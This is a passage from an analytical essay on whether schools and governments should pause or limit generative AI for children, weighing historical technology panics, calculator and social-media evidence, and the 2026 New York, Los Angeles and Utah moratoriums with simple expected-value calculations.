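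Sceptics can reply that people have good reasons to adapt before things go that far. A firm that runs short of skilled staff will pay to train them, and a university that can no longer trust essays can set oral exams. Chatbots are also easier to change than roads or chemicals. A road has to be dug up and lead stays in the soil, but a chatbot's maker can change it centrally and overnight. GPT-5 favours "delve" much less than earlier models did, according to Yakura and colleagues. Character.AI also used a central change to end open-ended chats for under-18s.

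This reply is strong when the harm comes from the product itself, but changing a product doesn't always change how people use it. Many more people used a "thinking" model after OpenAI made GPT-5 switch to one automatically, but pupils used Khan Academy's tutor no more than before when its chat window began opening automatically. A company also needs a reason to make the change, and people preferred the flattering chatbots that left them less willing to make amends. And companies can't update the copies of open models that users have already downloaded.

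Central control also means that a mistake can reach everyone at once. A badly written textbook affects only the schools that bought it, whereas an update that made a popular chatbot more likely to do pupils' homework for them could affect most of a country's classrooms by the next morning. If the company withdrew the update within a week, it would do little harm. If nobody noticed the problem for four years, the company could still withdraw the update just as quickly, but pupils would have four years of writing practice to catch up on.

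## Were earlier alarms about new technologies right?

In 1941 an American paediatrician, Mary Preston, published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". By then Americans owned 44 million radios, up from 1.5 million in 1923. Hardly anyone worries about radio now, and many parents would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

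*The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) opens with Preston's study and collects many such alarms. Philosophers in ancient Greece worried about what writing would do to society. In the 18th century, people feared that novels caused addiction and immoral behaviour. A writer in 1935 listed films, cars, telephones, sensational newspapers, comics and cheap paperbacks as things that had frightened parents before radio did.

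Sceptics can use this history against the argument that societies are committing to AI before they can judge it. They can argue that people have feared one technology after another and society has survived them all, so today's fears about chatbots are probably wrong too. Even if AI spreads fast and research is slow, on this view the chance of serious and lasting harm, *p* in the inequality near the start, is small.

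### How a panic runs its course

Orben named her cycle after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder up a hill forever. It has four stages:

1. **Panic creation.** A technology takes up more and more of children's time, and people blame it for something that already worries them, such as teenage crime. They tend to assume that it affects every child in the same way and that nobody can control it.
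2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians win attention by defending children against an industry, but leave scientists to find the solution.
3. **Wheel reinvention.** Researchers have no general theory to carry over from the last technology, so they start again by asking whether the new one harms children. They eventually find that it depends on the child and the content, although a report on radio was already looking at differences by age in 1941.
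4. **No progress, then a new panic.** The research comes too late to guide policy, and people start worrying about something newer.

A mistaken alarm can do harm, as the one over comic books did. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comics for young people's bad behaviour, and his work helped bring in laws restricting comics. Teenage aggression continued, and people later blamed video games and YouTube for it. Meanwhile, politicians could avoid causes that were harder to deal with, such as inequality.

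The fourth stage also weakens the sceptics' case. According to Orben, these panics usually ended because a newer technology took over, and research never settled the fears. If people stopped worrying about radio because television had arrived, we can't infer from that whether radio was safe.

Orben still thinks that truly harmful technologies will come sooner or later, and she agrees with Collingridge that waiting for full evidence may mean acting too late. Five years later, she and Matias published their warning about the slow pace of science. The two papers are compatible, because people can panic without good evidence and also lack it when they need it.

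Adults have another reason to be wary of their own alarm. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. But experience could calm people even if the technology was harming them, so teenagers who see nothing wrong with chatbots may also be mistaken. The study also notes that a new technology could still turn out to be dangerous.

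### Calculators

Calculators provide a better test because researchers measured their effects in many classrooms. Like chatbots, they also give pupils answers they would otherwise have to work out. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018) reviews two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) covered 54. The table shows how much better pupils did with calculators than without them, in standard deviations.

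| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without a calculator | +0.14 | −0.02 |
| Calculation, tested with a calculator | +0.64 | +0.32 |
| Problem solving | +0.20 | +0.22 |
| Attitude to maths | +0.19 | +0.20 |

The fear that calculators would ruin children's arithmetic was, on the whole, wrong. Pupils who had used calculators did about as well as others, or slightly better, on tests without calculators. Their biggest gains came on tests that allowed calculators, so those gains reflect what pupils could do with the tool.

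The alarm about calculators may have been right about one age group. In Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, calculator use lowered calculation scores by 0.15 standard deviations, nearly as much as the 0.2 by which GPT Base lowered exam scores in the Turkish school. The Grade 4 estimate comes from only seven studies, and a bad result in one grade out of many could be due to chance. But Hodgen and colleagues also describe a comparison of international test scores from 2007. Pupils of about that age did worse in countries that didn't restrict calculators, while pupils four years older did better where calculators were unrestricted than where they were banned. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with the Grade 4 result.

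How schools used calculators mattered too. *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984), a dissertation covering 79 research reports, found that pupils' basic skills improved, except in Grade 4, when they used calculators alongside traditional teaching. Teachers in one English project taught children to do sums in their heads by breaking up numbers, and expected them to judge when to use a calculator. A follow-up study found that these children understood arithmetic better than a comparison group and used calculators less. In *EEF publishes new review of evidence on Maths teaching*, the Education Endowment Foundation says primary pupils should use calculators regularly but not every day, and secondary pupils should have more frequent access.

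Even this research provides little evidence about long-term effects, because most of the studies Ellington pooled tested pupils immediately, and too few tested them again later to show what they remembered. The calculator evidence is therefore a good reason to think that pupils can use AI safely in lessons where they still practise without it, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of unsupervised homework.

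### Computers and dementia

Some people feared that a lifetime of digital technology would damage the mind, an idea known as the digital dementia hypothesis. Benge and Scullin tested it in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (2025), which pooled 57 studies of 411,430 older adults, averaging about 69 years old when the studies began. They found the opposite. People who used digital technology had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment of people who didn't. If 20% of non-users were impaired, for example, about 9.5% of users would be.

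This doesn't prove that computers protect the brain. Someone whose memory is failing may give up email because it has become confusing, which would make users look healthier even if email did nothing. Studies that followed people over time are better evidence, and in those the rate of cognitive decline was 26% lower among users. The association remained after Benge and Scullin allowed for differences in health, income and other factors. But the studies lasted about six years on average, and mental decline can start long before a doctor diagnoses it.

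The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary computer use causes mental decline in older people. It is much less informative about children and chatbots. These adults grew up before most homes had computers, so they learned to read, write and argue without them. They were also using digital technology in general, most of which doesn't write for its users.

### The dispute over social media

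Researchers have studied social media for well over a decade and still disagree about it. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, is the best-known proponent of the view that it has harmed young people. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, from the spring of 2026, sets out seven lines of evidence for this view. Some of it comes from young people, parents and the companies' own documents. The rest is academic research, and three findings are particularly important:

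- In a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, depression was about twice as common among those who spent at least five hours a day on social media as among those who spent less than an hour.
- A meta-analysis of 32 experiments found that people's symptoms of anxiety and depression fell when they cut down on social media, although most of the experiments lasted only a week or two.
- Young people's mental health worsened as fast internet connections spread through Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States.

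Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Depressed teenagers may spend more time online because they are depressed. People in the experiments knew they were cutting down on social media and may have expected to feel better. Fast internet also brought games, films and much else, so its effects may not be due to social media alone.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski argue in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (2026) that the evidence is far less settled. They write that studies following people over time generally find small or mixed effects. They also compared three sets of official American advice. The Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access further, while the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the research didn't show social media changing adolescents' health across the population.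 The public was getting conflicting advice from bodies that had mostly read different studies, with less than 1% of sources common to all the reports.

Sceptics often cite Orben's own research. According to Future, she found that technology use accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in young people's well-being, nearly the same as eating potatoes. A figure that small can be compatible with a doubling of depression. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 teenagers use social media heavily. If 12 of them are depressed, compared with 54 of the other 900, depression is twice as common among heavy users (12% against 6%), yet heavy use accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in who is depressed.

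If social media caused the whole difference, it would have made six of those 1,000 teenagers depressed. In a country with 20 million teenagers, the same rate would mean 120,000 people. The two sides can therefore describe similar data very differently, though neither description shows what caused the depression.

### Why experiments on individuals may miss the effect

Experiments on individuals might also miss harm to a whole group. Bak-Coleman and colleagues explain this with an imaginary test of whether high demand for electricity causes blackouts. Engineers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations. The rest of the grid compensates and nothing fails, so they conclude that demand is harmless. If they raise demand at many substations instead, the whole grid goes down, including the substations they left alone. The engineers again see no difference between substations with and without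 added demand, and reach the same wrong conclusion.

An experiment in which scattered individuals leave Instagram doesn't measure what would happen if a whole school left. A teenage girl who leaves while her friends still plan everything there may miss parties and feel lonelier. If everyone at her school left too, they would have to plan parties some other way, and she might be better off.

A short trial can even suggest the opposite of the long-term effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that a two-week study of people who quit smoking would mostly find irritability and weight gain.

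These examples are a good reason not to treat a small effect in a short trial as proof of safety. But they aren't evidence of a larger effect, and anyone could use them to dismiss every reassuring result. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing whole schools that limit a technology with schools that don't.

Juries have held social media companies liable while scientists still disagree about the effects of social media. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young user of Instagram and YouTube, and a New Mexico jury found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children. Each jury ruled on the evidence in its own case, so the verdicts don't settle how social media affects teenagers in general.

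The debate over social media supports the premise that understanding comes slowly, whichever side is right. A parent who wondered in 2012 whether Instagram was safe for her ten-year-old would still have had no agreed answer when the child turned 18.

### Sweden and Denmark go back to books

Sweden was once a leader in digital education, but in 2023 its government announced a return to more printed books and handwriting (Ars Technica, *Sweden goes back to basics, swapping screens for books in the classroom*, 2026). Preschools no longer have to use digital tools, and a new curriculum with more emphasis on books should be fully in place by 2028 (Politis, *Sweden limits screens in schools as government returns to books*). Denmark brought tablets into classrooms in 2011 and has since moved to ban phones in schools and spend more on textbooks (Gadget Review, *Denmark Bans Smartphones In Schools,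 Invests Millions In Books*).

Opponents of AI in schools cite these reversals as a warning. The Progressive Post's *From attention to attachment* argues that both countries digitised their schools without robust evidence that it would help, and that schools are about to repeat the pattern with AI. Linda Fälth, a Swedish researcher in teacher education, told Undark that Sweden reversed course partly because of doubts about whether digitisation had been based on evidence, and worries about distraction and shallower reading (also reported by Ars Technica).

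The evidence that screens caused Sweden's problems is thin, however. Swedish fifteen-year-olds' PISA scores fell sharply in 2012 and again in 2022, when nearly 24% of pupils lacked basic reading comprehension (Open Magazine's *Why Is Sweden Ditching Screens for Books, and What Happens Next?*). But many things besides tablets can change a country's test scores, and according to Politis, officials said only that too much screen time "may be" one cause. A supporter of the reforms told Michigan Public (2026), "we believe that books and more traditional ways of learning are better for kids". That may well be true, but Sweden did not run a trial to test it. My Modern Met's *Why Swedish Schools Are Cutting Back on Digital Learning* mentions a comparison in which pupils who used devices scored higher than those who used no technology.

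The latest PISA results, published in September 2026, make the cause harder to identify. Sweden had its worst results in 25 years, even though it had begun returning to books, according to Sweden Herald's *Swedish students post worst PISA results in 25 years* (2026). But The Straits Times' *More scrolling, less reading* (2026) reports that teenagers' reading was at its lowest level this century across the countries tested, so Swedish school policy can't be the whole explanation. The Straits Times also reports a link between chatbot use and lower science scores, but this may be because pupils who struggle with science ask chatbots for more help.

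It is also too early to say that Sweden's reforms have failed. The fifteen-year-olds who took the tests had spent most of their schooling under the old policy. A child who was five in 2025, when preschools were first allowed to stop using digital tools, won't turn fifteen until 2035.

Sweden's move from tablets back to printed textbooks counts partly against the premise that AI use will be hard to reverse. The country has spent about $200 million on printed textbooks and teaching materials, or roughly $18 for each of its 11 million people. The cost is low, but the change is slow, with five years between the announcement and the full new curriculum. Because Sweden did not phase tablets in or out at randomly chosen schools, nobody can say with much confidence how either decision affected children's reading.

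### What history can't show

A society can survive a technology that harms it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that nobody will ever know what America would be like if cars had not become its main form of transport. Likewise, children who grew up with television became functioning adults, but nobody can check whether they would have read more or slept better in an America without it.

A warning about a new technology can also be right even if people later get used to what they lost. Writing might have made people worse at memorising long poems, for instance, but few people today would give up writing to get that ability back. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* says that portable cameras, drones and wearable devices all set off privacy panics that faded as people adapted, and that some worries about AI may fade too. But people who adapt to cameras everywhere may still have less privacy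 than they used to, even if they no longer expect it.

The list of past panics is also selective. Suppose people raised the alarm about 20 new products and were right about five. Later generations would probably remember those five as discoveries, as they do with lead and cigarettes, and call the other 15 panics. Every alarm on the list of panics would then be false, even though a quarter of the original alarms were right. To estimate how often alarms are right, historians would have to collect them before anyone knew how they turned out.

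Some warnings also seem wrong in hindsight because people heeded them and prevented the harm. If a school limits calculators because parents are worried, and its pupils learn arithmetic well, the worry may later seem unnecessary.

This history doesn't prove that current fears about AI are correct, and it is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, especially those that treat all children and all uses alike.

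### Is generative AI a different kind of tool?

People who worry about AI often reply that it differs from anything before it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, give one reason it might. Earlier tools took over storing information and doing calculations, whereas generative AI can take over composing the thought itself. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which numbers to multiply, but she can paste the whole question into a chatbot and get an answer with the reasoning written out. Margondai and colleagues call this a hypothesis with early and limited support, and give considerable weight to the reassuring evidence on calculators and older adults.

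The other difference is that a chatbot answers like a person. The Progressive Post argues that technology companies once competed for people's attention and now compete for their emotional attachment. Radio also brought a friendly voice into the home, but it said the same thing to every listener, while a chatbot can ask a lonely boy about his day and remember his answer the next day. The month-long trials found little effect on the average adult's well-being, so this difference is a reason to study children's use closely rather than evidence of harm.

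People have long claimed that the latest technology is unlike all the others. In 1935 the director of the Child Study Association of America thought radio was worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". The claim is more convincing when people explain how the difference would cause harm and researchers can test that explanation. The claim about AI and reasoning meets this standard better than most, since experiments have already found that people who mainly ask AI for answers often do worse afterwards than those who ask for explanations.

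The calculator studies suggest how the two views might fit together. Calculators did little harm to most pupils but may have harmed those aged about nine, perhaps because many were still learning the arithmetic that the calculator did for them. If that is the reason, the vulnerable period for arithmetic is fairly short. It may be longer for the skills a chatbot can replace. A chatbot can also plan an essay, solve an equation and weigh up a historical argument, and pupils are still learning to do those things at eighteen.

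## Can deployment be paused or limited until more is known?

If pupils are still learning to plan essays and weigh arguments at eighteen, schools could keep chatbots away from them until researchers know more about the effects. New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States, has tried this twice.

### New York's two bans

New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023, a few weeks after its release. Los Angeles had already done the same, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*. By May, New York's schools chancellor, David Banks, had lifted the ban. Gioino (2026), in *Mamdani to New York City kids*, quotes him as blaming "knee-jerk fear" for it and arguing that pupils would need to understand AI at work. Banks had no better evidence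 for lifting the ban than the city had for imposing it, because researchers had learned hardly anything in those four months about how ChatGPT affects pupils. The Turkish trial didn't start until that autumn.

In March 2026 the New York City Department of Education (2026) released draft guidance on AI for public comment. The draft gave uses of AI traffic-light ratings and rated most pupil use yellow, which left the decision to individual teachers. It drew about 6,500 comments, according to Brookings. GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026) reports that 29 of the 51 council members signed a letter objecting that the city had not involved parents and teachers enough or addressed pupils' privacy. Kamar Samuels, the chancellor, admitted the draft had "missed the mark", and the city stopped buying new classroom software for nearly two months.

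On 2 September, eight days before the start of term, Mayor Zohran Mamdani announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI in New York City schools (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). It applies to nearly 600,000 children, from two-year-olds to eighth-graders (aged about 13). Assistive technology for disabled pupils and tools for children learning English are exempt. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade.

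High schools have more freedom. Up to 50,000 high school pupils, about 17% of the total, can take part in five supervised pilots, and all high school pupils must take two 45-minute lessons about AI each year. New York City still blocks companion chatbots and general ones such as ChatGPT and Claude in every grade (Hidalgo, 2026, *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*).

The main change since September concerns which products the policy covers. The mayor had said the city would drop 38 programs or disable their AI features, but he didn't name them. Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) published the list on 23 October, after more than a month of requests. It included popular reading and maths curriculums, and a chatbot the Education Department had developed itself. A handful of companies had already switched off their AI features and received permission to carry on. But six weeks into the school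 year, several companies still insisted that their products contained no AI of the kind the city prohibits.

### Los Angeles, Utah and a five-year proposal

Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on the same day, surprising several members of its school board. Until then, pupils aged 13 and over could use approved AI tools once they had completed a lesson on digital citizenship, according to K-12 Dive. The district now blocks generative AI for all its roughly 378,000 pupils. Dale explains in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* that the filter works on district laptops and tablets, and on pupils' own devices when they are signed in to their school accounts. Pupils who sign out on their own devices can use any AI tool they like.

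Utah chose a permanent rule. The Utah Legislature's *Classroom Technology Amendments* (2026) requires school districts to make sure, before any school uses a classroom technology, that it helps pupils learn and is safe for their physical, cognitive and emotional development. Under the state's model policy, pupils may not complete schoolwork with generative AI unless a teacher authorises it for a specific purpose. Districts must adopt policies by July 2027, and KSL's *Utah's 'tip of the spear' strategy* gives 2027–28 as the target for putting them fully into practice.

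In principle, Utah's law solves the problem of late evidence by moving the burden of proof. A district has to show that a product is safe and useful before allowing it in the classroom, so nobody has to prove that it harms children to keep it out. But the legislature appropriated no money for the law, so districts must find the evidence themselves or rely on what vendors give them. A strict district would have to reject nearly every AI product, since no study has followed children's development over years of use, while a lenient one could accept almost anything, because one of the tests requires only "evidence, data, or demonstrated educational value".

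In April 2026, the child advocacy group Fairplay led more than 250 experts and organisations in calling for a much longer pause of five years on student-facing generative AI in American and Canadian schools (Gioino, 2026, *Doctors and education experts who studied AI’s impact on the young*). During the pause, they want independent audits, a vetting process for new products and a public register of every AI tool in schools. They would permanently ban any product that failed.

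| | Who it covers | How long | What pupils may still use at school | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Nearly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade | 2026–27 | Assistive and language tools | A coalition of pupils, parents, teachers and experts reports in April 2027 |
| Los Angeles | About 378,000 pupils in all grades | 2026–27 | No generative AI on district devices or accounts | A school board committee works on a policy until April 2027 |
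| Utah | Pupils at public schools across the state | No end date | AI that a teacher authorises for a specific purpose | Districts write policies by July 2027 |
| Fairplay's proposal | All pupils in the US and Canada | Five years | No student-facing generative AI | Audits, vetting and a public register |

Other districts may follow. In Chicago, a parents' group asked school board candidates to pledge a three-year moratorium, and about half had signed by August, according to Axios' *School board candidates split on AI use limits* (2026). The pledge cites the Brookings premortem's conclusion about the risks of generative AI.

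### The case for slowing down

Rebecca Winthrop of Brookings takes her slogan, "slow down to go fast", from a school district leader who, before buying any AI tools, had his staff audit pupils' screen time and work out which ways of teaching would benefit from AI and which would resist it. Winthrop argues that the risks to pupils' thinking are real, that exemptions can protect the useful applications, and that schools need to regain parents' trust. Parents have some reason for their distrust, since Utah found that half of its schools' software did not comply with agreements on pupils' privacy.

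Her point about exemptions is persuasive, because the uses of AI in schools with the best evidence are mostly ones that New York still allows. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, from Stanford SCALE, summarises a review in which tutoring worked best when AI supported a human tutor. The evidence for AI tutors on their own was much less convincing. In two trials, between 40% and 47% of pupils never opened the program, and a school would lose little by withdrawing a tutor that so many pupils don't use.

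A pause by a large district can also change the products. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, says that restrictions can push companies to remove the worst features. Some companies switched off their AI to stay in New York's schools, which supports her view, though they may have done so only there. Meg Leta Jones, a professor at Georgetown University, hopes that moratoriums will give people time to work out what a safe product for schools would look like. But she would prefer schools or communities to decide for themselves, because views on technology differ so much within a big district.

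Some supporters of a pause or limits overstate the evidence. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school pupils, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. That exception covers the trial in Sierra Leone, which Google helped to run. But Oreopoulos and Low had reported gains in Tennessee middle schools the month before, though the AI tutor itself accounted for little of the improvement. Fairplay's coalition relies partly on the small EEG study of "cognitive debt". It also cites research in which pupils with ChatGPT did worse on tests even when their AI tutor withheld direct answers, whereas in Turkey the tutor that gave only hints left exam scores roughly unchanged.

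Emily Cherkin, who co-wrote the coalition's report, compares classroom AI to a hospital that offers children a new drug and asks parents to trust it. The comparison is fair as a complaint about the lack of vetting, but drug companies learn whether a drug works by giving it to some patients and comparing them with others. If no pupil in two countries used AI at school for five years, researchers could audit the products for privacy and dangerous answers, but they couldn't find out how the products affect children's writing.

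### The case against

Pupils can still use AI at home. New York's policy offers little help with homework written by a chatbot, which many teachers consider the biggest problem, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). Officials have also not explained how they will enforce the rules inside schools. In a poll that Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) describes, 55% of teachers said pupils mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work. If most of that use happens on phones and home computers, a school ban does not prevent it, but it does stop the supervised lessons in which AI tutors have done best.

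It's also hard to separate generative AI from other software. Victor Lee, an education researcher at Stanford, told Klein that it now powers some predictive text, translation apps and design tools, so schools can't simply turn it off. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the AI summary that Google places above its search results, but a pupil looking something up will probably read the summary before remembering the rule.

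A ban may also take away useful tools. Richard Buery, a former deputy mayor of New York who now runs the Robin Hood Foundation, said that teachers were using these tools to give pupils faster feedback and to make lessons that parents could use at home. He called a ban without exceptions the wrong decision. The policy does have exceptions, including for the disabled pupils and English learners whom other critics worry about most. But a child who reads badly and has no diagnosis doesn't qualify, though she might have benefited from a reading tutor that listens to her.

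Many business leaders argue that children who don't use AI will be unprepared for work. More than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, signed an open letter calling for compulsory computer science and AI education. But the letter concerns high schools, where New York is adding lessons on AI. The argument is much weaker for a nine-year-old, because companies will have replaced today's chatbots many times before she looks for a job. Winthrop replies that children must learn to think before they learn to use AI to do that thinking for them. That order is plausible, but no one has tested it by introducing AI to similar children at different ages and comparing them years later.

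The investor Bill Ackman, the most visible critic of the pause, promotes Alpha School, a private network with a campus near City Hall. Its pupils do two hours of academic work a day with AI tutoring software, for nearly $65,000 a year. Alpha claims that its pupils rank in the top 1% to 2% nationally, but it doesn't have to report results to the state. Even if the claim is true, children whose parents can pay that much would probably do well at most schools.

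### When is a pause worth its cost?

The two sides disagree about how much pupils lose during a pause and how much anyone learns from it. A rough test, which adapts the earlier inequality about waiting, puts both into standard deviations of pupils' test scores. As before, *p* is the chance of lasting harm and *q* the chance that waiting reveals it in time. *L* is the size of the harm for the average pupil, and *b* the benefit that pupil forgoes. The pause pays if

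*p* × *q* × *L* > *b*.

Take some invented numbers. Suppose there is a 30% chance of lasting harm of 0.4 standard deviations, an even chance that the pause reveals it, and a cost of 0.03 standard deviations from a year without AI. Then the left side is

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06,

which is twice the cost, so the pause pays. If the chance of finding the harm is only one in ten, the left side falls to 0.012 and the pause doesn't pay. With these numbers, *q* has to be above 0.25. Someone who is quite worried about AI can therefore still oppose a pause, if she thinks that nobody will learn anything from it.

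A longer pause is harder to justify. If each year without AI loses a benefit of 0.03, five years lose 0.15. Even if researchers were certain to discover any harm, the left side would be only 0.3 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.12. Fairplay's coalition would presumably reject the invented numbers, since it sees no proven benefit in classroom AI. If *b* is zero, a pause of any length loses no benefit.

The test ignores false alarms. Suppose AI is harmless, which has a 70% chance in this example, but there is a one-in-five chance that the city wrongly concludes otherwise and keeps it out of schools for another ten years. That mistake would cost 0.3 standard deviations, so it adds

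0.7 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.042

to the cost of the pause. The total is then 0.072, and the pause no longer pays even with *q* at 0.5.

The test also leaves out the benefit of sparing pupils a year of whatever harm AI does at school, whether or not anyone discovers that harm. If a year's use did lasting harm of 0.1 standard deviations, avoiding it would be worth 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which exactly equals the loss from the pause. But *L* should count only harm that schools can prevent. If three quarters of the 0.4 came from chatbots at home, a school ban could prevent at most 0.1, unless parents also responded to the findings by changing what happens at home.

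### What can New York find out in a year?

The value of New York's pause as a source of knowledge depends on *q*, and the city has made a high *q* hard to achieve. All the schools up to eighth grade stopped at once, so none can serve as a comparison. Los Angeles, the obvious city to compare with, stopped on the same day. Researchers could compare New York's test scores with earlier years, but the city also limited screen time in September, so they couldn't tell which policy had caused a change.

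No one outside the Education Department knows how much AI pupils were using before, either. According to Chalkbeat, officials have admitted that they have little hard data and have declined to release the results of a survey of schools. Leonie Haimson, a privacy campaigner on the department's AI working group, told Gioino that officials had refused to give the group a list of the AI products in schools, citing confidentiality agreements with the vendors. If pupils were hardly using AI in class, removing it wouldn't change their results much, however harmful it was.

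The pilots may provide better information, but pupils in them will use AI very little. New York City Public Schools expects pupils using Quill, a reading and writing program, to spend 15 minutes a week on it. At that rate they would need 48 weeks, longer than a school year, to reach the 12 hours that pupils in Sierra Leone had in eight weeks. Schools apply to take part, so the pilot schools are likely to have keener teachers than the rest. The city is still developing what it calls a "limited evaluation plan". It could make the pilots much more informative by using a lottery to choose among the applicants.

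The mayor's office promises that a review of all classroom technology will consider its effect on learning. But the school system's current review process covers only privacy and security, and the city can't yet judge whether a product helps students learn. Campaigners for a longer pause have complained about the lack of measures for evaluating tools, Mills Rodrigo reports. The coalition's report is due in April, before the school year ends, so it can't cover a full year.

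New York could learn more about what pupils lose when AI tools are turned off. Roughly 1,600 schools operate in the city, and 222 of them used Amira, a digital reading tutor whose AI components officials said would be turned off. Researchers could check whether reading scores in those schools fell compared with similar schools that had never used Amira. Schools that chose Amira may differ from the others, so the comparison would give only a rough idea of one part of *b*. Researchers would learn much less from it about whether five years of using AI leave a child worse at reading.

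For lasting harm, then, *q* is probably closer to 0.1 than to 0.5. The better reasons for New York's pause don't depend on a discovery by April: the pause has few drawbacks, may prevent some harm while it lasts, and gives the city a chance to bargain with vendors. If the city still lacks good evidence at the end of the year, it will face the same choice again, much as Banks did in 2023.

### The value of waiting

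Opponents of AI regulation have used an economic theory of when to delay a decision. In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) borrows the idea of a "real option", the right but not the obligation to make an investment later. For example, a company that isn't sure about a new factory may do best to wait until it knows more about demand. Rinehart argues that governments should treat AI laws the same way, waiting to see where problems arise and relying on existing law, such as consumer protection, in the meantime.

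The same theory can favour delaying deployment. Rinehart quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who describe this kind of investment decision as "a choice between adopting now or deferring the decision until later". A school district considering an AI tutor has the same choice.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tutor has a 60% chance of being good for pupils and a 40% chance of being bad. A good tutor adds one point a year for ten years, while a bad one subtracts one point a year for as long as the district keeps it.

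| What the district does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts now and can't go back | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 | 2.0 |
| Waits a year, learns the truth, adopts only if it's good | 0.6 × 9 | 5.4 |
| Adopts now, learns the truth in a year, drops it if it's bad | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 | 5.6 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then adopts for good | 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 9 | 1.8 |

If the district can't reverse its decision, adopting the tutor still looks worthwhile because the expected value is positive, but waiting is far better, provided that someone learns how the tutor affects students in the meantime. If the district can easily drop the tutor, trying it is slightly better than waiting. That advantage disappears if a bad year does more than 1.5 points of damage, as it might for a child who would otherwise have learned to write a paragraph that year.

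The theory therefore supports delaying whichever step is harder to undo, whether a company or a regulator would take it, as long as waiting brings information. Rinehart's argument is strongest against a detailed law that legislators would struggle to repeal. It is weaker against a school moratorium that expires after a year. New York lifted its first ban within four months, but the second may be harder to lift because parents have since organised. Mills Rodrigo expects organised opposition to any attempt to roll back the new restrictions.

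### Age limits and companion chatbots

Outside schools, governments have mostly set conditions on chatbots rather than paused them. New York State's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's Senate Bill 243 in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. In New York, companies must also remind users at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. In California, they must give this reminder every three hours to users they know to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break.

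Lawmakers don't need a long study to justify sending suicidal teenagers to a helpline. The benefit of giving users reminders that they are talking to an AI is less certain. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, too little to ever see a reminder. The rule is aimed at much heavier users, who are the right people to worry about, but it may not help them much, because labelling replies as AI did not detectably weaken the effects of flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiment.

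Neither law sets up research into whether AI companions affect people's relationships. From July 2027, companies must tell California how often they referred users to crisis services. These counts will be useful, but a rise could mean that more users were in distress, more people were using companions, or the software had become better at detecting distress. The state also won't learn from the counts whether users are seeing less of their friends.

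Age limits are simpler. Character.AI has one, and Anthropic's terms bar users under 18. But Gioino notes that MagicSchool AI, one of the most widely used AI platforms in American schools, is built on Anthropic's models. An age limit on one product may therefore have little effect on which models children encounter.

Australia has gone further with social media, barring under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms since December 2025. Its law requires an independent review within two years, while the American laws on AI companions don't require any review of the effects on users' social lives.

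### Testing and slowing the most advanced models

The US government has begun to examine the most capable models before companies release them. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that set up a voluntary framework that lets the government access a model for up to 30 days before its release. The government can also stop a deployment within days. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

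There is no sign that these tests cover learning or relationships, but outsiders can't be sure. The Information reported in November that the administration has refused to release information about the framework. Even a government that made these effects a priority couldn't measure the effect of years of chatbot use in 30 days. It could check some features that matter for children, such as whether a model flatters its users or gives a pupil the full answer when she asks for a hint.

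Proposals to slow AI down in general mostly aim instead to keep people from losing control of very capable systems or using them to cause a disaster. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies doubted that their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some wanted training to stop. Brookings' *As AI leaders call for slowdown, children need a voice* (2026) argues that this debate also matters to families with young children.

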